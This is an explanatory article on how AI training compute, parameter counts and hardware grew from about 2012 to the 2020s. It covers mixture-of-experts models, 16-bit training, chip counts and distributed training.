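| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | Language | 2.0 × 10^24 |

The compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 38 million from 2011 to 2021, or about 5.7x a year. The largest run of 2021, FLAN, used twice as much compute as the next largest, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but growth would still be about 5x a year with ERNIE as the endpoint.

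Growth was far from steady. The largest training run of 2018 used only 1.3 times as much compute as the largest of 2016. The record then rose about 230-fold between May 2018 and September 2021, doubling roughly every five months. These figures suggest a pause of two or three years rather than a permanent slowdown. Under the earlier estimate for AlphaGo Zero, there would instead be a peak in 2017 that other models took more than two years to match. This interpretation relies on a handful of models, so a single revised estimate could change it.

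### Possible causes of the slowdown

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers ran out of spare capacity. Until about 2018, most experiments were small compared with the available hardware. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could train them on small but fast-growing groups of GPUs. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

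The timing in the current list fits this explanation quite well. GNMT's training compute was already within a factor of two of 10^22 FLOP in 2016, but no model passed that level until NVIDIA's Megatron-LM in September 2019. Whatever the obstacle was, developers then overcame it quickly. Eight months later, GPT-3 used 28 times as much compute as Megatron-LM.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't fit this explanation well, because DeepMind evidently had enough hardware in 2017 for more than 10^23 FLOP, counting the simulated games. But simulated games can run on separate machines with little coordination, while the chips that train one large network have to exchange results constantly. Developers may have lacked ways to use many chips for a single network more than they lacked chips.

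That would support another explanation, engineering difficulty, which Epoch AI proposed in 2022. Splitting a large model efficiently across many chips often took a dedicated team of engineers. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. OpenAI found a bug that had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

Budgets must have limited growth at some point. If training compute doubled every 3.4 months, a $10 million training run would become a $1.3 billion one within two years unless computation became cheaper. Epoch AI cites an estimate of $10 million for all the cloud computing in Google's T5 language-model project, which was not the largest of its time. No developer of the period is known to have spent close to a billion dollars on a single run, so growth at that pace could not have lasted long. Budget limits do not explain, however, why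 growth slowed around 2018 in particular.

The global chip shortage started in 2020, too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018, though it may have delayed some later runs. In Germany and Austria, GPUs sold for up to three times their recommended price in 2021. Even so, several language models from the second half of that year used two to six times as much compute as GPT-3.

Epoch AI also listed undisclosed models as a possible cause, and these are harder to rule out. In 2018, OpenAI wrote that many other applications at AlphaGo Zero's scale had become possible and "may already be happening in a production context". Nobody has since identified an unpublished run from those years large enough to fill the gap.

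## How parameter counts reached the billions

Model size grew on a different timetable from training compute. Well-known networks grew less than sixfold between AlexNet in 2012 and BERT-Large, a Google language model, in 2018. GPT-3 appeared 19 months after BERT-Large and was about 500 times as large.

| Date | Model | Developer | Task | Parameters | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | Images | 60 million | Yes |
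| September 2014 | VGG-16 | University of Oxford | Images | 138 million | Yes |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | Language | 340 million | Yes |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Language | 1.5 billion | Yes |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | Language | 8.3 billion | Yes |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | Language | 11 billion | Yes |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | Language | 17 billion | Yes |
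| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language | 175 billion | Yes |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | Translation | 600 billion | No |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | Language | 1.6 trillion | No |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Language and images | 1.75 trillion | No |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Language | 530 billion | Yes |
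| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | Language | 280 billion | Yes |

The dense models doubled in size about 13 times between AlexNet and Megatron-Turing NLG, and nine of those doublings came in the 19 months before GPT-3. These landmark models were not always the largest of their time, since Google had already trained a network with more than a billion connections in 2012.

Most of the steps up to GPT-3 enlarged an existing design. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the smaller of their two models 110 million parameters so that they could compare it with OpenAI's first GPT, which was the same size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

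Enlarging a design sometimes required changing it. *Megatron-LM* found that BERT-like models got worse as they grew, until NVIDIA's researchers rearranged the layer normalisation, a step that keeps the values inside a network in a stable range. Results then improved steadily up to their largest BERT-like model, which had 3.9 billion parameters.

### Growth before and after 2018

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, measured growth in model size across 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Before 2018, size grew about 1.3x a year, doubling every 39 months. After that, it grew about 8x a year, doubling every four months.

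These rates describe the typical notable model, not the largest. The fitted line for the earlier period reaches only 30 million parameters in 2018, half as many as AlexNet had in 2012. The later models also vary widely in size, and time explains only 31% of that variation.

Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier dataset, covered 139 systems. It showed no jump in model size in 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence that deep learning had continued an existing trend until it overtook other methods. But growth in the size of language models accelerated sharply sometime between 2016 and 2018. Epoch AI's estimate of the new doubling time was imprecise, given as four to eight months in the summary and three to five months later in the text.

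The 2021 analysis gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months before the acceleration, compared with 39 months from Villalobos and colleagues. Most of the difference probably arises because the estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI judged its figure by eye for the years from 2000 onward, whereas Villalobos and colleagues fitted one straight line from 1952 to 2018. Their line rises from about 10 parameters to 30 million, which is 21.5 doublings. If size doubled every 18 to 24 months after 2000, nine to twelve of those doublings came in the last 18 years, leaving one every four or five years before that.

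The two figures are compatible if growth was much slower before 2000. The data include too few early models to confirm this, since 80% of the 238 models date from after 2010.

Growth in model size sped up at about the time growth in frontier training compute slowed. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that this was due to the rise of large language models, which have many parameters for the compute used to train them. When language models replaced game-playing systems as the largest training runs, parameter counts could rise even if total compute did not.

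### Language, vision and games

Before 2018, model size grew at about the same slow rate in every field that Villalobos and colleagues examined. Afterwards, language models grew fastest, vision models grew at a moderate pace, and growth among game-playing models slowed. Game-playing models were also the smallest, which surprised Epoch AI because playing games seems more complicated than classifying pictures.

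This is partly because vision and game networks do a lot of computation with few parameters. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, lists the parameters of VGG-16 layer by layer. One fully connected layer, in which every input has its own connection to every output, has 102.8 million of the network's 138.4 million parameters. The second convolutional layer has only 36,928, or 0.03% of the total, but the network applies them at each of 224 × 224 positions in the picture. That takes about 1.85 billion multiply-adds per image, 18 times as many as the fully connected layer needs.

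AlexNet had the same imbalance. None of its five convolutional layers held more than 1% of its parameters, yet removing any one made the results worse, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Later designers saved parameters by dropping the large fully connected layers. Microsoft's ResNet-152, from 2015, was more accurate than VGG-16 with fewer than half as many parameters.

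Networks that play Go use even more compute per parameter. A convolutional layer that covers the whole board uses each weight at 19 × 19 = 361 points, so a forward pass takes 722 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 per token for a dense language model.

Vision researchers also had less data to train on. AlexNet's training set had 1.2 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. A label of that kind carries about 10 bits of information, so the full set supplied about 12 million bits to train 60 million parameters. The network overfitted, meaning that it fit its training images too closely to do well on new ones. Its creators wrote that without adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images, they would have had to use much smaller networks. A language model needs no labels because it learns by predicting each token in its training text, and OpenAI had 40 gigabytes of web text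 for GPT-2.

Epoch AI suggested that vision models may have been smaller because data was limited or because they used more compute per parameter. It also suggested that language researchers might have had more money and hardware. It did not test any of these explanations, and they could all be true.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

From 2020, nearly all notable models had either fewer than about 20 billion parameters or more than 70 billion. The researcher Derek Jones noticed this gap in 2021, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could explain it. They assumed that model size grows exponentially with random scatter around the trend, and fitted the growth rate and the amount of scatter to the real data. They then generated 10,000 artificial datasets, each with 238 models on the real dates, and found the widest gap in each between two groups of at least ten models. They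 estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

That figure probably overstates the evidence for a gap. Ten thousand simulations are too few to measure such a rare event directly, so the estimate must involve extrapolation. The test also assumes one growth rate for the whole period, although the same study found that growth became nine times as fast in 2018. When Villalobos and colleagues repeated the test on the 71 language models alone, the probability rose to 0.02. For models outside language, vision and games, it was 0.23, so chance could easily explain the gap there.

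The dataset also included only the largest model from each paper. This left out a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, as well as Google's 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and 68-billion-parameter version of FLAN. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic was left out because it did not meet the notability criteria.

The gap in model sizes at first ran from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The 137-billion version of FLAN lowered the upper end in 2021, and Chinchilla lowered it to 70 billion in 2022. That same year, GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, raised the lower end to 20 billion.

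One explanation Villalobos and colleagues favoured is an engineering threshold. Memory limited the GPUs in a single machine to training models of up to about 20 billion parameters. A larger model had to span several machines with slower connections between them, which took a lot of new engineering. Once developers had done that work, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters cost less than going from 20 to 40 billion. The threshold existed, but the practitioners who corresponded with the researchers did not name it as a major factor in choosing a model's size.

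EleutherAI noted that a finished model with 20 billion parameters could run on one GPU, while one with 40 billion could not. This mattered because EleutherAI wanted many people to use its model. But Meta also wanted to widen access when it released OPT-175B, which ran on 16 GPUs.

Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for a different explanation, GPT-3's tenfold jump in size. Developers who wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text needed a model at least as large, unless they had a better way of training, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Developers with other aims had no reason to train a model that large. The models fit this explanation quite well. Most of those above the gap set records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it included Arabic and Japanese language models, a speech recogniser and several tests of new methods.

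An earlier jump in model size left no gap, which counts against this account. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times as large as previous language models. Villalobos and colleagues reply that the 2020 jump raised training costs much more. Developers also had more reason to care about size by then, because they had scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute.

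Unequal budgets do not fully explain the gap in model sizes. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind could all afford models within the gap, but they published notable models on both sides of it. Developers on both sides mostly used GPUs and TPUs that cloud companies also rented out, although Jones had suggested that larger models needed specially built computers.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the gap would probably close within a couple of years, and it did. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B.

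The gap also complicates estimates of the growth rate after 2018. When Villalobos and colleagues treated the two sides separately, model size doubled every eight months among the 102 models below the gap but showed no trend among the 27 above it. This result comes partly from sorting the models by size, because a model too large for the lower group is counted in the upper one and so cannot make the lower group's trend steeper. Still, the lack of a trend in the upper group suggests that GPT-3's successors mostly matched its scale instead of repeating its jump.

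### Mixture-of-experts models

The three largest models in the table of landmarks are mixture-of-experts models, which leave most of their parameters idle on any one token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has a feed-forward block, which consists of two tables of weights that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks instead of one. These are the experts, and each has its own weights. The layer handles a token in four steps:

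1. A router, which is a small table of weights, computes a score for every expert from the token's current values.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The layer sends the token to the experts with the largest shares, usually one or two.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's share and adds up the results.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses two experts per token, it keeps the first two and rescales their shares to 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert outputs 10 and the second outputs 20, the combined result is about 12.7. The layer doesn't run the other two experts on this token, and the token doesn't change their weights in training.

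A block the size of one of BERT-Large's has about 8.4 million weights. Replacing it with 64 experts of the same size would bring the total to 537 million. If each token went to only one expert, it would pass through 8.4 million weights, plus a router of 65,536. The block would have 64 times as many parameters, but its compute would rise by less than 1%.

Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more. The rarely used experts are then wasted. Experts usually sit on different chips, so the other chips also have to wait for the busiest one.

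Developers deal with uneven routing partly by capping the number of tokens each expert processes. Suppose a batch has 800 tokens, the layer has four experts, and the cap is 25% above an equal share, or 250 tokens each. If the router picks the first expert for 500 tokens and each of the others for 100, the first expert processes 250 tokens and its remaining 250 skip the layer unchanged.

They also add a penalty for imbalance to the error that training reduces. To calculate it, the Switch Transformer multiplies the fraction of tokens each expert receives by the expert's average share from the router, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. An even split among four experts gives 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. The lopsided batch above gives 4 × (0.625² + 3 × 0.125²) = 1.75 if the router's average shares match the fractions of tokens. Google multiplied this penalty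 by 0.01, enough to push the router towards an even split without interfering much with the main task.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed in 2017 how far this method could raise parameter counts, and two later Google systems took it further:

| Largest version | Parameters | Experts per layer | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | 137 billion | 131,072 | 4 |
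| GShard, 2020 | 600 billion | 2,048 | 2 |
| Switch Transformer, 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 2,048 | 1 |

In the 2017 model, each expert had about a million weights and each word passed through four experts, so a word used roughly 4 million of the layer's 137 billion weights. The model's predictions improved as the number of experts rose to 65,536, but the version with 131,072 did worse. The largest Switch Transformer had about 140 times as many parameters as the largest T5 model but used about a seventh as much compute to process the same passage.

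Idle parameters can still be useful. A smaller Switch model with 7 billion parameters used the same compute per token as a T5 model with 220 million, but reached the same error in about a seventh of the training time. However, idle parameters still take up memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest Switch Transformer fill more than 3 terabytes.

Some claims about record sizes leave out sparse models. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* called its 17-billion-parameter model the largest ever published, although Shazeer's had reached 137 billion three years earlier. Brown and colleagues were more careful and wrote that GPT-3 was ten times as large as any previous "non-sparse" language model. It was only 1.3 times as large as Shazeer's 2017 model.

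### Embedding tables

Embedding tables can also add many parameters with little compute, because a network looks up only one row for each incoming token. BERT-Large's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, each with a row of 1,024 numbers. *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) gives the resulting total of 31,254,528 parameters, which is about 9% of the model.

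Differences in vocabulary size can explain small disagreements between published parameter counts. Devlin and colleagues reported 340 million parameters for BERT-Large, but Brown and colleagues listed 355 million, the same count as for RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large has the same number and width of layers as BERT-Large, but its larger vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens adds embedding rows with about 20 million parameters. Brown and colleagues presumably used RoBERTa-Large's count for BERT-Large.

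Word2Vec consists almost entirely of embeddings. Villalobos and colleagues recorded a large version with around 10 billion parameters, several times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019, and treated it as an outlier. A vocabulary of 10 million words with 1,000 numbers per word would reach that size. Some older statistical translation systems, such as Hiero from 2005, were also large because their parameter counts grew with the vocabulary. This is partly why language models were larger than vision models even before deep learning.

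GPT-2 and similar models, however, reuse the embedding table at the output, where they compare their result with every row to score each possible next token.

The largest model in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as GPT-3. Such systems can store a row of parameters for each of huge numbers of users, pages or products, but look up only the few rows needed for each recommendation. Epoch AI had too few examples to tell whether recommendation models had always been so large.

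### Which comparisons are fair

Parameter counts are most comparable between dense models of the same design trained on similar amounts of data. Turing-NLG and Megatron-LM nearly meet these conditions because Microsoft copied NVIDIA's training settings and used the same type of data. Each model was trained for 300,000 updates on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 157 billion tokens in total. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about twice as much compute.

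The ratios diverge once the data or the design changes:

| Comparison | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG to Megatron-LM | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 to Turing-NLG | 10 | 20 |
| 13-billion version of GPT-3 to largest T5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Turing-NLG, which nearly doubles the ratio of their training compute. T5 differs in design as well as data. It has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, and each token passes through only one of them. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, points out that this design has twice as many parameters as an encoder alone. Brown and colleagues therefore counted only half of T5's parameters as active for each token. On that basis, the 11-billion-parameter T5 uses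 about as much compute per token as a GPT-style model with 5.5 billion parameters.

The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model indicates how much memory it needs, and the active count indicates how much compute it uses. Neither reliably predicts quality, because idle experts improve results less than the same number of dense parameters would. Parameter counts are even less useful for comparing models from different fields. The image model VGG-16 and the smaller BERT language model have similar counts, but most of VGG-16's computation takes place in layers that hold about a tenth of its parameters.

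Wu Dao 2.0 had exactly ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, as much of the news coverage noted. The Beijing Academy published no paper on the full model, so its active parameters and training compute remain unknown. FLAN, the largest training run of 2021 in Epoch AI's list, had less than a tenth as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0.

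## Where the extra compute came from

In 2012, AlexNet's creators expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results. GPUs did become much faster over the next eight years, but developers gained far more compute by using more of them at once. The chip-time method calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and training time, so the growth in compute between any two training runs is the product of the changes in these four factors.

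### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days, with each chip achieving 24.6 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the published total. Each of AlexNet's two cards achieved an estimated 0.52 trillion FLOP/s.

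| | AlexNet | GPT-3 | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000x | 12.3 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.58 | 125 | 79x | 6.3 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 20% | 0.6x | −0.7 |
| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 14.8 | 2.7x | 1.4 |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | about 630,000x | 19.3 |

Changes in peak speed and utilisation together made each chip about 47 times as fast in practice. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the doublings in compute came from adding chips.

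The number of chips is the least certain figure in the table. OpenAI published GPT-3's total compute and told Patterson and colleagues how fast each chip ran, but Patterson and colleagues inferred the 10,000 chips from a blog post and used that number to calculate the days of training. The post, NVIDIA's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, says that OpenAI trained its models on "part of" a Microsoft cluster. It separately describes a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI and announced in May 2020. Microsoft declined to give The Register (2020) more technical details.

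The evidence does support an estimate of chips multiplied by time, about 148,000 chip-days for GPT-3 compared with 11 for AlexNet. Patterson and colleagues point out that 1,000 chips running for 20 weeks would have done the same work. In that case, GPT-3 would have used 500 times as many chips as AlexNet for 27 times as long, and extra chips would account for slightly less than half of the doublings.

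Google's runs are better documented because most of the people who wrote the paper worked at Google. Its Meena chatbot trained for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, each achieving 42.3 trillion FLOP/s. Meena used 512 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 81 times as fast, for 5.5 times as long. Extra chips account for about half of the doublings in compute here too, so they were the largest source of growth even without the doubtful figure for GPT-3.

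### From CPUs to GPUs

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, has a few complex cores that run varied instructions quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores. GPUs were designed for graphics, which involves repeating the same calculation for many points in a picture. They also suit neural networks, because most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers, and different cores can work on different parts of the result at the same time.

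Many slow cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Power use rises roughly with the square of a core's clock speed, so a core running at a quarter of the speed needs about a sixteenth of the power. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that 16 of these slower cores use as much power as one fast core but do four times as much work. GPU cores are also simpler, which saves more energy.

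GPUs became easier to use for training AI models after 2006, when NVIDIA replaced the separate graphics units on its chips with general cores that could run many kinds of program. The timing mattered because yearly gains in general-purpose CPU performance slowed dramatically just as machine learning began to require much more computation, as *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (2019) describes.

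### Matrix units and 16-bit numbers

The peak speed of the chips used for training rose about 200-fold in ten years:

| Chip | Introduced | Arithmetic | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 32-bit | 1.58 |
| K20 | 2012 | 32-bit | 3.5 |
| K80 (two GPUs on one board) | 2014 | 32-bit | 8.5 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit | 19 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16-bit, matrix units | 46 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16-bit, matrix units | 125 |
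| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16-bit, matrix units | 123 |
| A100 | 2020 | 16-bit, matrix units | 312 |

Only a small part of this rise came from doing the same arithmetic faster. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the A100 reaches about 20 trillion FLOP/s, 12 times as much as the GTX 580. The remaining factor of 16 came from using numbers with fewer bits and from circuits that only multiply matrices.

A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up less of the chip than one for 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit. 16-bit numbers also need half the memory and data traffic. NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs gained hardware support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Before then, software had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic.

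Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, followed in 2017 with the V100. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-add per clock cycle. Each of the V100's matrix units multiplies two 4 × 4 tables and adds a third, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds, in a single cycle. The V100 has 640 of these units and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles a second, which gives its peak speed:

640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 ≈ 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s

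The units also reduce data movement, because the chip uses each number it fetches from the first two tables in four multiplications.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that matrix units working on 16-bit numbers were about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so switching to them equalled about seven years of normal progress. The gain was largely one-off, though later chips extended it by using even shorter numbers.

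### Training with less precise numbers

Developers could use the new circuits only if networks still learned properly with 16-bit numbers, and simply switching to them often failed. Training changes each weight by a tiny amount at a time. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and the update is 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1. After a thousand such updates, the weight is still 1 when it should be 1.1.

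*Mixed Precision Training* (2017) keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight so that small updates add up instead of being lost. Each training step makes a 16-bit copy for the forward and backward passes, then applies the update to the master copy. In one of the paper's tests, this matched the accuracy of full 32-bit training, while updating the 16-bit weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy. The extra copy makes the weights take up 50% more memory than in 32-bit training. Total memory use still falls by roughly half, because most of it goes to the intermediate values of the forward pass, which are stored in 16 bits instead of 32.

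Very small gradients cause a separate problem. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 6 × 10^−8, so a gradient of 10^−8 becomes zero. Multiplying the error by a constant, say 1,024, before the backward pass solves this. Every gradient becomes 1,024 times as large, so 10^−8 becomes about 10^−5, which the format can hold. Dividing the gradients by 1,024 before the update restores their original size. NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models soon automated these steps. *Mixed-Precision Training for NLP and Speech Recognition with OpenSeq2Seq* (2018) describes turning them on by changing one setting.

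### Google's TPUs and measured speed

Google designed its own chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, around large matrix units. Patterson and colleagues measured how fast several chips trained the same translation model, the larger version of the original transformer:

| Chip | Measured speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 6.7 | 35% |
| TPU v2 | 28.8 | 63% |
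| TPU v3 | 61 | 50% |

The TPU v2 ran 4.3 times as fast as the P100, a GPU of about the same age, although its peak speed was only 2.4 times as high. It also used less power. The later TPU v4 reached 93 trillion FLOP/s on the same model. Google's researchers made these comparisons of their own company's chips, but they published their measurements.

Chips with almost the same peak speed could perform differently. The V100 achieved 20% of its peak on GPT-3, while the TPU v3 achieved 28% to 39% on four of Google's large models. The models and the number of chips also differed, so the choice of chip may explain only part of this gap.

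One general reason for low utilisation is that memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the speed at which chips read from memory doubled only about every four years. A faster chip therefore spends more of its time waiting for data, unless it uses each number it fetches in more operations.

### Speed per dollar

Faster chips make training cheaper only if their price rises more slowly than their speed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The 32-bit speed that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. They trusted the slower rate more because the faster one could mean that researchers had started to buy better GPUs.

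Earlier estimates varied widely, mostly because of the number format. According to AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), recent trends would make computation ten times cheaper in 17 years with 32-bit numbers, 10 years with 16-bit numbers, and 5 years with 16-bit multiply-adds. Epoch AI, whose overall rate implies about eight years, thought the five-year figure unreliable because it appeared to rest on only nine data points.

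Comparing speeds in different number formats can make progress look faster still. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling every 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such figures compare 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Using 16-bit speeds wherever the hardware supported them, they found that the speed of each year's fastest NVIDIA datacentre GPU rose by 69% a year between 2007 and 2025. The launch prices of these GPUs rose by 23% a year, so speed per dollar improved by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

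Progress has been faster recently. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The estimate excludes gains that come only from using numbers with fewer bits.

None of these rates comes close to the growth of training compute. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, a doubling every 2.46 years makes computation about nine times cheaper. Multiplying by the full eightfold gain from matrix units and 16-bit numbers raises this to about 70. That estimate is generous because the chips with these features were also expensive. Compute grew about 630,000-fold, so developers had to pay for the remaining factor of about 9,000 by buying or renting more chip time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) makes the general point that adding chips or hours raises the cost of training almost as fast as it raises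 the compute.

### More chips up to 2017

OpenAI divided the early years of the trend into periods by how many GPUs researchers used. Before 2012, few used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s. From 2014 to 2016, the large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. New methods and faster connections between chips then made much larger projects possible, at least for some kinds of work.

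| Run | Year | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GTX 580 | 5.5 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 Titan Black | 15 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | 8 K20 | 10 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 16 Titan X | 5 |
| Xception (images) | 2016 | 60 K80 | 30 |
| Neural architecture search | 2016 | 800 K40 | 28 |
| T5 | 2019 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 |
| Meena | 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Up to 10,000 V100 | 14.8 or more |

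The architecture search used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet by the chip-time method. It had 400 times as many chips and ran for five times as long, but each chip was only 2.7 times as fast. Its 800 GPUs trained thousands of small networks rather than one large one. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) reports that AlphaZero learned Go from 140 million games on 5,000 processors in two weeks. Most of those processors were also presumably playing separate games rather than training one large network.

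### The mix since 2018

Epoch AI has split the growth of training compute since 2018 in the same way, using 63 frontier models. It left out models that developers had adapted from existing ones.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

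The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI directly measured for training compute. Many models lack one or more of the figures, so each rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had a figure for it, and Epoch AI left it out.

The number of chips used in training had grown faster in the first half of the decade. It rose 2.3x a year from AlexNet in 2012 to Xception in 2016, and 4.2x a year from AlexNet to the architecture search. These increases accounted for 50% and 70% of the growth in compute, respectively, compared with 41% since 2018. Each early rate depends on just two runs, while Epoch AI fitted trends to dozens. Still, one would expect the rise to slow, because going from two GPUs to 60 took a modest budget, while a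 30-fold increase from Meena would have required more than 30,000 chips.

Chip speed contributed unevenly. Peak speed rose 15-fold between the K80 in 2014 and the V100 in 2017, mainly because of 16-bit numbers and matrix units. Most of this jump falls between the two periods. When Epoch AI started its analysis in 2017 instead of 2018, its estimate of chip speed growth rose from 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

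Longer training accounts for a third of the growth in Epoch AI's analysis, compared with about a fifth to a quarter in the two early comparisons. Some runs already lasted a month in 2016, so part of this increase must come from the years after 2021, which the analysis also covers. This split fits Epoch AI's separate hardware data, in which the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019, close to the 2.4x a year from more chips and faster chips combined.

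Longer training runs can't supply a third of the growth indefinitely, and Epoch AI thinks compute may grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. To keep the same pace with runs of constant length, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by about 2.6 each year instead of 1.7.

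## How training was split across thousands of chips

Extra chips speed up training only if they can share the work on one network without spending most of their time waiting for each other. Google researchers did this with ordinary CPUs before large groups of GPUs were common. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

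"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) split each copy of its network across 169 machines and trained five copies on different parts of the data. Separate machines, called parameter servers, stored the current weights. Each copy fetched the latest weights, computed a gradient on 100 images and sent it back, without waiting for the other four.

A slow or broken machine therefore delayed only one copy of the model. But while each copy computed its gradient, the others kept changing the weights, so the gradient was slightly out of date when it arrived. Dean, Corrado and colleagues wrote in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012) that little theory supported this method for deep networks but that it worked remarkably well in practice.

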